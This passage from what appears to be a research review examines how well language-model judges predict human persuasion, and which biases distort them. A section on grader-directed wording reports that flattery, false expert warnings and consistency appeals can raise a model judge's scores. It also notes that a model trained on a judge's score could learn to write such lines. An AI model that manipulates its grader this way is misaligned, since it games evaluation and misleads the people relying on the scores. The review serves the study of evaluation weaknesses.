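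The figure for effect is high because the judge is instructed to base this score on the poster's own responses. A poster who awards a delta also explains how their view has changed, so the judge can often read the outcome in the dialogue. This is useful in a benchmark where the simulated person has already replied, but it isn't evidence that the judge can predict which argument will work. The same limit applies to the forecasts from complete transcripts in PUPPET.

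Han and colleagues also ran a test closer to prediction. They replaced the poster's last turn with one written by a model and had the judge score the result. The AUC fell to 0.67 when the model had a profile of the poster based on their activity and writing style, and to about 0.61 when it did not. These results are close to the estimates for Chen and colleagues' models.

| Judge and score | What the judge saw | AUC |
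|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' eight models, playing the poster | The post and one reply | 0.56 to 0.63 (estimated) |
| Han and colleagues, effect | Dialogue with a simulated last turn, no profile | 0.61 |
| Han and colleagues, effect | Dialogue with a simulated last turn, with profile | 0.67 |
| Han and colleagues, quality | Complete dialogue | 0.77 |
| Han and colleagues, effect | Complete dialogue | 0.96 |

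The AUC of 0.77 for quality needs another explanation, because the judge was instructed not to base that score on whether the poster changed their mind. But the judge saw the poster's responses and gave all three scores in one answer, so the outcome may have influenced the quality score. Han and colleagues also appear to have pooled dialogues from different posts, whereas Chen and colleagues compared replies to the same post. Pooling may have raised the AUC, because a judge can then distinguish the dialogues partly by recognising which posters are open to persuasion.

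Forecasts from unfinished discussions were also poor. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, cut discussions off partway through and asked two versions of Llama 3.1 for the probability that a delta would follow. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a delta, 0 for none). Compared with always forecasting the average success rate, the larger model's error was 35% greater and the smaller model's was 22% greater. After the researchers used some of the data to rescale the forecasts, the errors were still 2% to 3% greater. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

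### An earlier test on debate votes

*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested models against votes from debate.org, a website that has since closed. Voters had recorded which side argued more convincingly, and which side they agreed with before and after the debate. Each question had three possible answers (for, against or tie), so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

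In 833 political debates, GPT-4 agreed with the majority about which side was more convincing 60.5% of the time, and individual voters did so 60.7% of the time. For a set of 121 debates, models and crowd workers also used the text and each voter's background to predict the voter's position after the debate. GPT-4 was right in 44.4% of cases and the crowd workers in 39.9%.

Rescala and colleagues reasonably conclude that models match people at these tasks, but neither models nor people did well at the second. The second task is also a poor test of persuasion, because most of what determines a voter's position may predate the debate. GPT-4 predicted voters' positions before the debate with 42.8% accuracy from their background alone. Its predictions of their positions after the debate, made with the help of the debate, were only 1.6 points more accurate, a difference well within the margin of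 error.

### Errors in the deltas

A reply without a delta may have failed to persuade the poster, or the poster may never have read it. Tan and colleagues tried to exclude unread replies by using only discussions in which the poster was still responding after at least three unsuccessful lines of argument. *The language of opinion change on social media* uses a stricter comparison group of 504,550 comments that the poster answered without awarding a delta. Chen and colleagues chose their unsuccessful replies at random and do not describe checking whether the poster had read them.

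However, unread replies probably explain little of the models' poor results. Among comments that posters certainly read, because they awarded a delta or answered in some other way, about 7% won a delta. If posters had never read half of the unsuccessful replies in Chen and colleagues' pairs, and those replies would also have succeeded 7% of the time, only 3.5% of the "unsuccessful" labels would be wrong.

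Other errors are harder to estimate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some replies counted as unsuccessful may have persuaded the poster after further discussion. Tan and colleagues found that in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth, but a judge given only the text has no information about the order of replies. The same reply might also persuade one poster and not another who holds the same opinion. Each reply has only one poster, so researchers can't measure this variation by adding readers or repeating the conversation.

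The models' training data may also have included these discussions. Tan and colleagues' collection has been public for a decade, and the *Webis ChangeMyView Corpus 2020 (Webis-CMV-20)* (2020), the source of Han and colleagues' dialogues, is a public archive of the forum up to September 2017. Memorizing who had won a delta would raise a model's agreement with the deltas, so it can't explain the low kappas, though it could have inflated the better results.

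### How well people predict deltas

Chen and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same pairs, so their study can't show whether models are worse at this than human observers. In the closest comparison, *In Opinion Holders' Shoes* (Guo, Zhang and Singh, 2020), 29 American military reservists read 72 discussions from the forum and rated the persuasiveness of each comment from 1 to 5. Comments that had won a delta averaged 3.42, and the others averaged 3.18. Given how widely the ratings varied, this difference corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57, at the low end of the range for Chen and colleagues' models.

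The comparison is rough because Guo and colleagues used different discussions, only 102 of the comments had won a delta, and the reservists rated comments in the context of the whole discussion. The reservists also agreed only moderately with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40). But the result fits O'Keefe's finding that people's ratings identified the more effective of two messages little more often than chance. It also suggests that the kappas are low partly because it is hard for any outsider to predict a delta.

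The text contains more information than the eight models used. Hidey and McKeown (2018), in *Persuasive Influence Detection*, trained a small neural network on the forum's deltas, and it picked the successful opening reply in 69% of Tan and colleagues' pairs. They report that it outperformed untrained people on the same data. The network had learned what works on this forum from thousands of examples, which neither those people nor Chen and colleagues' models had received.

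The difference over new content is harder to explain by the difficulty of the task. Random errors in the deltas would pull people's odds ratios towards 1, but would not turn a preference for replies that stayed close to the post into an apparent preference for new content. Human observers might still make the same mistake as the models, because a point that is new to the poster may not seem important to someone who never held the opinion. Testing this would require asking people to judge Chen and colleagues' pairs.

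## What model judges reward

A judge's preference for a feature of a text makes its persuasiveness ratings less accurate only if people respond to that feature differently. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) introduces a benchmark that changes one feature of an answer while keeping its quality the same, and counts any shift in a judge's preference as bias. One such feature is concreteness, meaning details such as numbers and technical terms. Favouring needless numbers is a fault when judging helpfulness but may make a judge more accurate about persuasion, since Anthropic's most persuasive arguments came from the prompt that allowed invented statistics.

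To establish that a feature contributes to the gap between model ratings and attitude change, researchers have to show that judges reward the feature when nothing else changes, and that it has a smaller effect on people's attitudes, or none.

### Length

People who compare chatbot answers tend to choose the longer one. In the preference data behind *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for judges, they chose the longer answer in about 70% of comparisons. Developers train chatbots on choices like these, so a model could learn that longer is better and apply that rule when it judges answers.

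Recent tests disagree about whether model judges prefer longer answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges on MT-Bench, which contains 2,391 comparisons that human experts made between chatbot answers. For each judge, they correlated the difference in length between the two answers with the verdict. The highest correlation was 0.010. They conclude that the preference for length has shrunk greatly since 2023, but caution that they used a single set of instructions.

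*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but no better, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs the standard error could be as high as 0.14, so the last two models may have no length preference. When the longer answer was better because the shorter one had been cut off, all five models chose it at least 88% of the time.

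Norman and colleagues also used Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, and found correlations of only 0.001 and 0.003. This is likely because the answers in MT-Bench differ in quality, and length sways these models mainly when answers are of similar quality. Competent arguments for the same claim often are, so length may affect judges of persuasion more than the MT-Bench results suggest.

Researchers can correct for length statistically. *Play Favorites* (2025) compares judges' scores with people's scores for the same texts and adds a term for length to the regression. In simplified form,

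judge's score = a + b × human score + c × length

A positive c means that the judge rewards length more than people do. Another method is to balance the test set, as *JudgeSense* did by including equal numbers of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. An earlier version was also balanced this way, but one group was harder, with people unanimous on 16% of its pairs compared with 54% in the other. A judge that was good at pairs that divided people would therefore have looked biased about length.

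To apply the regression to persuasion, a researcher would replace the human score with measured attitude change, but noise then distorts the result. Suppose a perfect judge's scores equal the messages' true effects, which correlate with length at ρ, and the measured changes have a reliability of r. With the true effects and length in standard units, the regression gives

c = ρ(1 − r) / (1 − rρ²)

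If ρ is 0.3 and r is 0.16, one of the plausible values for Anthropic's data, then c is 0.26. Even an error-free judge would then appear to favour length, because the noisy measurements only partly capture the larger true effects of longer messages.

Longer messages do seem to persuade people more. On ChangeMyView, length predicted success with posters at least as well as it predicted the models' verdicts. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), a study co-led by Philipp Schoenegger, reports a similar pattern in conversations. Its main experiment had 1,242 participants. Some took a quiz with two possible answers to each question, while others were paid for talking quiz takers into an answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose their partner's answer 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet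 and 59.9% of the time when it was a person. In a second experiment, DeepSeek V3 was not significantly more persuasive than people overall, but it was better than them at arguing for wrong answers.

The models wrote longer and more complex messages than people did.

| Average per chat | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 69.9 | 51.1 | 14.2 |
| Words per sentence | 10.9 | 9.2 | 5.4 |
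| Difficult words | 17.6 | 13.5 | 2.4 |
| US school grade needed to follow the text | 8.2 | 7.1 | 3.5 |

Liu and colleagues then estimated how much each of five features of Claude's writing contributed to its advantage. Only "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "definitely", had a significant effect, accounting for 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.7). The estimate for length was larger, at 4.8 points, but was not significant because its interval was so wide (−1.4 to 10.9). The researchers conclude that length alone isn't enough to explain the advantage. However, Claude wrote so much more than people that the analysis could hardly separate the effect of length from the effects of other differences between Claude and people. Length could therefore explain most of the advantage or none of it.

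Randomly assigning message length would give a clearer answer, but this is difficult in conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues included a condition that held AI to the average message length of elite debaters, about 51 words. The models followed length instructions so loosely that the researchers had to reset the target every day. They also slowed the AI's replies to the debaters' pace, so this condition can't separate the effects of length and speed.

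The content of the extra words also matters. Longer replies have room for more facts, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* identifies factual claims as a main driver of attitude change. Soumik's longer answers, however, were no better than the shorter ones. If facts persuade people and some judges also reward padding, those judges will rate many long messages accurately but overrate the ones with little content. People do seem to notice the difference between facts and padding. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of how verbose a text was correlated with its length at 0.87, while people's ratings correlated at only 0.44.

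A model simulating a reader may be swayed by longer arguments, as model judges can be. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that models changed their answers more often when another model had room to write a longer argument, particularly on questions with a correct answer.

### Fluency and polish

Training on human preferences could also teach a model to mistake good style for persuasive force. People comparing two answers may have no firm opinion on the content and choose the one that reads better. A model trained on thousands of such choices would learn to reward style, and would then score well when researchers tested it against more choices of the same kind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues more broadly that agreement with people means little where they had no real view. Testing this proposed mechanism would require training some copies of a model on preferences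 that favour polished writing and others on preferences that don't, then comparing them as judges.

There is better evidence that finished models reward one kind of polish, formatting. Soumik gave model judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown such as headings and bullet points. The bias towards markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

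Judges and people do differ here, but only two annotators were sampled, and they said which answer they preferred, not whether it had changed their minds. Formatting also can't explain low correlations in experiments where every message is plain text.

Model judges' preferences about prose style are less clear. Kim and Khashabi (2025) found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that casually worded objections swayed models more than formal critiques did, even when the casual objections gave no justification. If models simply preferred polished writing, the formal critiques would have swayed them more.

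Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tried to separate content from style in legal arguments. They took 15 cases on which appeal judges had disagreed, had four models write arguments for each side, and asked other models to decide the cases. In one test, two copies of the same model argued against each other, but only one had a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, winning 51% to 68% of the time. The two copies presumably wrote equally well, so the judging models must have been responding partly to legal content.

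Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of the arguments and chose the one in each pair they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Like the model judges, both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest. The model judges rated GPT-4o's arguments lowest, but neither graduate did. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs (kappa = 0.116), so their choices are a weak standard for identifying the model judges' mistakes.

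Fluent AI texts may also be too alike for style to predict which of them moves people. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude and DeepSeek wrote at similar reading levels, far above people's. When a feature varies less, its correlation with any outcome falls. If style correlates with attitude change at r across a varied collection of texts, and a second collection has only a fraction k of the spread in style, the expected correlation in the second collection is

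r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

Suppose style correlates with attitude change at 0.5 across all messages, but varies only a quarter as much (in standard deviations) among fluent ones. The correlation among fluent messages is then 0.14. Style may therefore matter a great deal to readers but give little help in choosing between two fluent messages.

A preference for polish can't lead a model judge to misorder texts that are equally polished. That preference should do the most harm when an evaluator compares AI writing with human writing, or a new model with a much older one. Sternlicht and colleagues' judges made the first kind of comparison when they rated GPT-4.1's speeches above those of expert debaters.

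People's responses to a confident, fluent style may also change over time. At the start of the quiz, Claude was about 13 percentage points more persuasive than people, but its advantage shrank by about one point with each question. Most of the decline came when Claude argued for wrong answers, which suggests that quiz takers learned to distrust it. A judge model's ratings would not reflect this change if it scored each message separately.

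### The judge's own beliefs

A judge may also rate an argument as persuasive because the judge agrees with its conclusion. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ConvinceQA, a collection of 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims. The claims include matters of opinion, misinformation and harmful claims such as stereotypes. Fifteen models rated the arguments' persuasiveness from 1 to 7.

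The simplest test used assertions with no supporting argument. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and the same sentence with "cannot" instead of "can" a 6, and its explanation listed "reliance on evidence" as a strength of the second version. People gave both sentences a 1. For the 12 models with published figures, the average gap between harmful claims and their negations ranged from 0.8 to 2.6 points, and it reached 3.4 points for misinformation. An unsupported assertion that matched a model's training could score 6 or 7, while a well-made argument for the other side scored 1 or 2.

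The researchers tried four prompts, including one that told the model to judge rhetoric regardless of whether it agreed. None removed the bias for harmful claims or misinformation, and the instruction to set agreement aside made it worse in 35% to 43% of conditions. In 88% of the failures they analysed, the model wrote in its explanation that the assertion had no evidence but justified a high score anyway, typically because the statement was true.

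A judge model could reasonably favor true claims if they are easier to defend. To rule out this explanation for the bias, Zahraei and colleagues invented a man named Soriel Anvik and trained a small model, OLMo-3 7B, on 1,002 documents praising him. Its score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its scores for two strong arguments against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that beliefs acquired in training can cause the bias. The average shifts were smaller, between about 1.0 and 1.7 points. The researchers also repeated the documents dozens or hundreds of times, so the test is a poor guide to how strong the effect is after ordinary training.

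Ordinary training may strengthen the bias too. In the Tulu 3 models, the average gap for misinformation grew from 2.4 to 3.3 points after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

People aren't neutral either. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments in which people's prior beliefs influenced their evaluations of political arguments more than the arguments' quality did. But averaging ratings from people with different beliefs partly cancels out their biases, while a single model's bias is the same every time. Readers who disagree with a claim also have more room to move towards it, so an argument that a model rates poorly could change many minds.

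How much this bias matters depends on which arguments an evaluator compares. Suppose a judge would be perfect except that it adds 1.25 points to arguments for claims it believes and subtracts 1.25 from arguments against them, a gap of 2.5. If the arguments' true persuasiveness has a standard deviation of one point on the judge's scale and is unrelated to the side they take, the correlation across an equal mix of both sides is

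1 / √(1 + 1.25²) = 0.62

Among arguments for the same claim, the bias adds the same amount to every score and the correlation is 1. An evaluator can therefore avoid much of the problem by comparing only arguments for the same claim. This won't help if the judge gives a score of 1 to every argument for a claim it rejects, because the scores then don't separate strong arguments from weak ones. Evaluators measuring how well a model can spread misinformation face this risk.

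### Self-preference

Anthropic suggested that models may overrate their own arguments. Text that resembles a model's own output might be easier for it to process, or the model might apply the same standards when judging an argument as when writing one. Norman and colleagues' audit of 21 judges covers order and length but not self-preference. *Play Favorites* measured self-preference by testing whether judges score their own texts higher than people's scores would predict. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured their own writing, and still favoured it when the researchers compared their scores with other models' scores instead of people's. Llama 3 8B underrated its own writing, and the bias in the remaining models was small. GPT and Claude models also favoured other models from the same company. Soumik found that judges choosing between Gemini's and Claude's answers did not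 consistently favour their own model family.

In the legal experiment, judges from several companies rated GPT-5.1 the most persuasive advocate and GPT-4o the least. A preference for their own models' writing would instead have led Claude judges to favour Claude and Gemini judges to favour Gemini. Such a preference could still have affected Anthropic's comparison, which mixed arguments by people with arguments by Claude models. It is a poor explanation for the low correlations in PUPPET, because GPT-4o had taken part in every conversation it judged, and a general preference for its own writing would have raised all the scores without changing their order.

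### Readiness to agree

AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that model judges accept over 96% of valid outputs but catch fewer than 25% of invalid ones. These figures correspond to an AUC of roughly 0.78 by the bell-curve calculation used for the ChangeMyView verdicts. The judges can tell valid outputs from invalid ones fairly well, but their threshold for rejecting an output is too high.

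Model judges may also accept an opposing argument because of how the conversation is arranged. Suttle and Lillis first had each model decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the other side. In one version, the model received only the facts and the argument. In the other, it also received its earlier answer, with the argument presented as a user's disagreement.

| Judge (with least reasoning) | Changed its decision after the argument alone | Changed its decision when also shown its earlier answer |
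|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81% | 65% |

Both versions used the same arguments, so the differences between the columns can't reflect how persuasive the arguments were. An evaluator who uses a simulated reader could therefore measure a model's deference to users instead of how persuasive the argument is. Kim and Khashabi also found that a rebuttal with detailed reasoning was more likely to sway models even when its conclusion was wrong. Such rebuttals may persuade people too, so this effect would make a judge less accurate only to the extent that people respond differently.

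Comparing two arguments avoids that problem, but the order in which they appear can affect the result. In the legal cases, reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model judge. Norman and colleagues found that order barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Qwen 3 8B chose the argument in one position about 69% of the time. Qwen was almost perfectly consistent when it judged the same pairs again, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, so repeating the test would not have revealed the bias.

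### Persuasive wording aimed at the grader

A text can also persuade the model judging it. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 models mark solutions to maths problems from 0 to 5. The solutions contained deliberate mistakes, and the researchers added sentences irrelevant to the mathematics. These sentences used seven techniques, such as flattering the grader, claiming that an expert had checked the work, or saying that the grader had "consistently supported" the method.

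The paper gives detailed results for four of the models on six sets of problems. Appeals to the effort behind a solution raised the average score in 23 of the 24 cases and appeals to consistency in 22, but pleas for pity did so in only seven. The largest increase from a single technique was 8%, when GPT-3.5's average rose from 3.88 to 4.19, and most were much smaller. The paper's average increases for each technique, up to 3.6%, leave out the cases in which the score fell. GPT-4o's scores fell in 28 of its 42 cases, including every case in which the text claimed that most people agreed with the solution.

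Telling one judge to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some techniques but not others, and asking it to reason step by step tended to increase the effect. When a judge compared 100 pairs of solutions, an appeal to consistency raised one side's win rate from 36% to 42%, though a change that small could be chance.

Judges that can check the facts may still defer to authority. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that a database transfer had moved all 200 records, but lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70 and failed the work after reading a false warning from an "expert".

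Hwang and colleagues did not test human graders. The effect they found is clearly a judging error in maths, where wording can't make a wrong answer right. When a judge rates persuasiveness, however, an appeal to an expert might also move human readers, and the judge should then reward it. The clearest threat to these ratings is wording that works only on models, such as a reminder that the grader was designed to value logic. Ordinary arguments seldom contain such lines, but a model trained to maximise a judge's score could learn to write them.

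### How well each explanation fits persuasion

A model judge's own beliefs are the best-supported explanation for what it rewards when rating persuasiveness. Zahraei and colleagues varied the belief directly, used persuasiveness ratings and included human raters, but they did not measure attitude change. The bias probably distorts comparisons between claims the most.

Models' readiness to agree ranks second. It appears in tasks where models decide whether an argument has changed their view, but it explains why models disagree about how many arguments work better than it explains why they choose the wrong ones. A preference for polish ranks third, because the strong evidence is about formatting and the human comparison comes from only two people. Some models do prefer their own writing, but that can't explain errors among texts by a single author. Wording aimed at graders has small effects,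 and the evidence comes from maths.

Length is the weakest explanation for the difference between judges' ratings and measured attitude change, even though some judges clearly favour longer texts. People also seem to find longer messages more persuasive, so a judge that ignored length might predict attitude change less well.

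## Whether better prompts or training close the gap

Evaluators can try to improve a model judge by rewording the question, giving the judge more information, combining several judges, or training a judge on the recorded effects of messages. Few researchers have tested these methods against changes in people's views. Most of the evidence on prompts comes from deltas on ChangeMyView, while the best evidence on training comes from conversations in which researchers measured attitudes.

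### Wording and format

Labruna and colleagues tested several prompts on 807 pairs of ChangeMyView replies from Tan and colleagues' collection. In each pair, only one reply had won a delta. Models usually rated each reply separately from 1 to 10, and the higher-rated reply counted as the prediction. The table shows the average accuracy of four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Random guessing would be right half the time.

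| What the judge did | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rated the reply without seeing the original post | 55.6% |
| Chose between the two replies in random order, without the post | 57.9% |
| Rated the reply after seeing the post | 60.4% |
| Saw the post, wrote an analysis, then rated the reply | 58.7% |
| The same, with the instruction "Let's think step by step" | 59.2% |

Writing an analysis before the verdict lowered average accuracy by 1.7 points, and the instruction to think step by step recovered only 0.5 points. That instruction raised Llama's accuracy by 4.6 points but lowered Gemma's by 3.8. With 807 pairs, the standard error for a single model is about 1.7 points, so much of this variation may be noise.

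When asked to choose between two replies, the models picked the successful one 78% to 85% of the time when it came second but only 31% to 38% of the time when it came first. Labruna and colleagues abandoned the method because of this order effect, perhaps too soon, since showing each pair in both orders makes the verdicts more useful. Gemma was right 85% of the time when the successful reply came second and 31% when it came first. If it never chose whichever reply came first in both orders, it chose the successful reply both times in 31% of pairs, the unsuccessful one both times in 15%, and whichever came second in the remaining 54%. Its consistent verdicts would then be right 68% of the time. Even if a coin toss settled the inconsistent ones, its overall accuracy would be 58%, compared with 54% when it rated the replies separately without the post.

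Changing the answer scale makes little difference. Labruna and colleagues gained one to two points by using a scale from 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis of textual features with scores from 0 to 100 instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and the models' preferences stayed the same. Changing the judge's role from poster to observer mostly affected the frequency of yes answers. No prompt that Zahraei and colleagues tried removed the bias towards claims the judge believes.

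One change to the prompt corrected a specific error in forecasts for Anthropic's data. Labruna and colleagues asked two models to predict each reader's final rating from the claim, the argument and the reader's initial rating. Both models kept predicting that support would rise, so the researchers added to the prompt that it could also fall. Root-mean-square error on the seven-point scale dropped from 2.09 to 1.89 points for Gemma and from 1.00 to 0.99 for OpenAI's o3. Even so, Gemma's forecasts were still slightly worse than predicting the average final rating for everyone.

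### Stable verdicts and correct verdicts

A judge may seem trustworthy if its verdicts stay the same when its prompt is reworded. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) asked a judge whether AI assistants had ended conversations by agreeing with a claim, disagreeing, staying neutral or refusing to engage. They then rewrote the prompt so that the judge gave its evidence and reasoning before its verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 275 of 299 conversations (92%).

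When two verdicts on the same conversation differ, at most one can be right. The two prompts disagreed in 8% of cases, so their average accuracy can be at most 96%. It could be much lower, because both prompts could be wrong about any number of the 275 conversations on which they agreed. Nogueira and colleagues had no human verdicts for comparison, so their test measures only how stable the judge's verdicts are when the prompt changes.

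### A separate score for each persuasion strategy

Labruna and colleagues mainly propose breaking the judgment into parts based on six persuasion strategies: attacking someone's reputation, justifying a claim, oversimplifying, distracting from the topic, calling on the reader to act, and using loaded or confusing language.

For each of the six strategies, the model reads a definition, the original post and the reply. It then writes an analysis of the reply's strengths and weaknesses and of whether the reply uses the strategy. If it isn't certain, it should assume the strategy is absent. The model then reads its own analysis and rates the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 10, so each reply gets six scores.

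The researchers either averaged each reply's six scores and chose the reply with the higher average, or used a small neural network to predict the winner. They trained the network on 2,746 other pairs, using the six scores for each reply along with their average, their variance and how evenly they were spread. The network can learn that some strategies matter more than others, or that two strategies work better together than either does alone.

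For the four models in the table, averaging the scores gave an accuracy of 61.5% and the network reached 62.7%, compared with 60.4% for just rating the reply after seeing the post. The best result, 64.5%, came from a network trained on o3's scores, and o3 was the only model for which the network was significantly better than averaging. These gains are small for a method that needs twelve answers per reply. Hidey and McKeown's network, which learned directly from the text, had reached 69% on pairs from the same collection.

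Naming the strategies seems to help a little. Each of the six scores is a rating of overall persuasiveness, so the benefit might have come from asking nearly the same question six times. To test this, Labruna and colleagues averaged ratings from six differently worded prompts that mentioned no strategies, and accuracy was only 58.5%. However, they had chosen the wording of the strategy prompts for each model based on accuracy on a separate set of pairs, which may explain part of the difference.

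The results on Anthropic's data look much stronger. A network using the strategy scores predicted readers' final ratings with a root-mean-square error of 0.82 points, compared with 0.99 for o3, and explained 81% of the variation in those ratings. The network also received each reader's initial rating, as the models had when they forecast directly, but Labruna and colleagues did not test how well that rating alone predicts the final one.

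It could account for nearly all of the result. The reported errors imply that final ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.88 points. If initial and final ratings correlate at r, a forecast from the initial rating alone has an error of

1.88 × √(1 − r²)

This is 0.99 when r is 0.85 and 0.82 when r is 0.90. A correlation that high is plausible, since most of Anthropic's readers moved by no more than one point. The network had another advantage over o3 because it had learned from 2,757 readings how far people usually move. The 81% therefore isn't evidence that strategy scores predict attitude change. A fair test would train the same network with and without the strategy scores.

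A third dataset was less prone to this problem. It contains conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, and Labruna and colleagues removed the potential donor's messages so that the model couldn't read the outcome. The network's R² for the size of the donation was −0.19, so its squared error was 19% larger than if it had predicted the average donation every time. The direct forecasts were far worse, with typical errors of about $100 even after the researchers reworded the prompt.

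### Audience descriptions and worked examples

Showing the judge the original post was the most useful change to the prompt in Labruna and colleagues' tests. It improved all five models, including o3, by 2.8 to 6.0 points. The post in effect describes the audience, because the poster explains what they believe and why. But it also shows which opinion the reply is disputing, which the judge might not otherwise know. Judges in most experiments already know the claim, so they have less to gain from a description of the reader.

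Tests have found that describing the people to be persuaded helps slightly. Adding participants' profiles barely improved the forecasts that Shen and colleagues collected. Chen and colleagues gave their models no information about posters beyond the post itself, and they suggest trying richer descriptions next.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports a more direct test of whether such information helps to persuade people. In some conversations, a model that chose replies for their likely effect was also given the participant's initial attitude, their reasons for it, and details such as age, education and party. Across this and other ways of tailoring conversations, personal information added 0.43 points to the attitude change (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), compared with an effect of 8.5 points without it. No single method added more than one point. If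 people respond to the same arguments in similar ways, information about the reader would do little to improve a judge's ratings.

An evaluator could also put examples in the prompt, such as pairs of arguments with a note of which one changed more minds. Labruna and colleagues gave their judges no examples, so their results can't show whether this works. One obstacle is that the examples themselves may be wrong. If true effects and noise both follow bell curves, an experiment ranks two randomly chosen arguments correctly with probability

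1/2 + arcsin(√r) / π

where r is the reliability of the average attitude change and the arcsine is in radians. For a reliability of 0.16, one of the plausible values for Anthropic's three-reader averages, this is 63%, so nearly four in ten examples would teach the judge the wrong lesson. With a reliability of 0.80, about 15% would. Choosing pairs with large measured differences would reduce the errors, but those pairs would also be the easiest to judge without help.

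### Averaging several judges

Averaging reduces errors that differ from one judge to the next, but it can't reduce an error that all the judges make. Suppose each judge's score is

J = T + B + e

where T is the message's true effect, B is a bias that every judge shares, and e is an error specific to that judge. If the three parts are independent, the average of k judges correlates with the true effect at

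σ_T / √(σ_T² + σ_B² + σ_e²/k)

Each σ is a standard deviation. Adding judges shrinks the last term but doesn't change σ_B. The table assumes that individual errors vary as much as the true effects do.

| Number of judges | Correlation without shared bias | Correlation if shared bias varies as much as true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 |

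Model judges probably share some biases. Averaging Chen and colleagues' eight models would keep their preference for replies that stay close to the original post. The models also agree with one another more than with the deltas, so a panel of them could look reliable while making the same mistakes. Four judges in Nogueira and colleagues' study all gave the same verdict on 70% of conversations, and at least three agreed on 91%, but that doesn't show how often the majority was right.

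Averaging over wordings of a prompt seems to help even less. In Labruna and colleagues' study, averaging over six general prompts was no more accurate than using one (58.5% against 58.7%). Combining different models could work better, because their errors are less alike. When the researchers compared strategy scores from five models, most pairs agreed only slightly to moderately, with weighted kappas from 0.10 to 0.55.

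### Training on measured attitude change

A more ambitious remedy is to train the judge on measured attitude change. This requires a large collection of messages or conversations, with each person's attitude recorded before and after. The model predicts the final attitude from the text, and training reduces its errors. Researchers then test it on people and texts that were not in the training data.

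Training on measured attitude change differs from training on people's judgments, as Pauli and colleagues did, because a scorer trained on judgments learns which texts people call persuasive. Noise also does less harm in training than in a handful of examples in a prompt. One person's attitude change is weak evidence of how persuasive a conversation was, but over thousands of conversations the random errors tend to cancel out, and a model can learn which features go with larger changes. The amount of data matters, however, and RoBERTa learned little from Anthropic's few thousand readings.

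*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* provides the largest test. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to predict how persuasive a conversation would be from the exchange so far. In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and this scorer selected the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness. The researchers randomly assigned participants to conversations with or without the scorer.

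This design avoids the main weakness of the PUPPET forecasts. All the candidate replies at a given turn are for the same person, with the same starting belief, so the scorer increases persuasion only if it correctly identifies which replies work better.

Using a scorer to choose replies made two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, more persuasive, adding 2.3 points to an average attitude change of 7.3 points. For commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively, the scorer made no difference in the second experiment (−0.1 points) and added 0.8 points in the third. Overall, the gain for these models was 0.6 points on an average effect of 9.8. Training open models to imitate the most persuasive conversations, without a scorer, added only 0.3 points, which was not significant.

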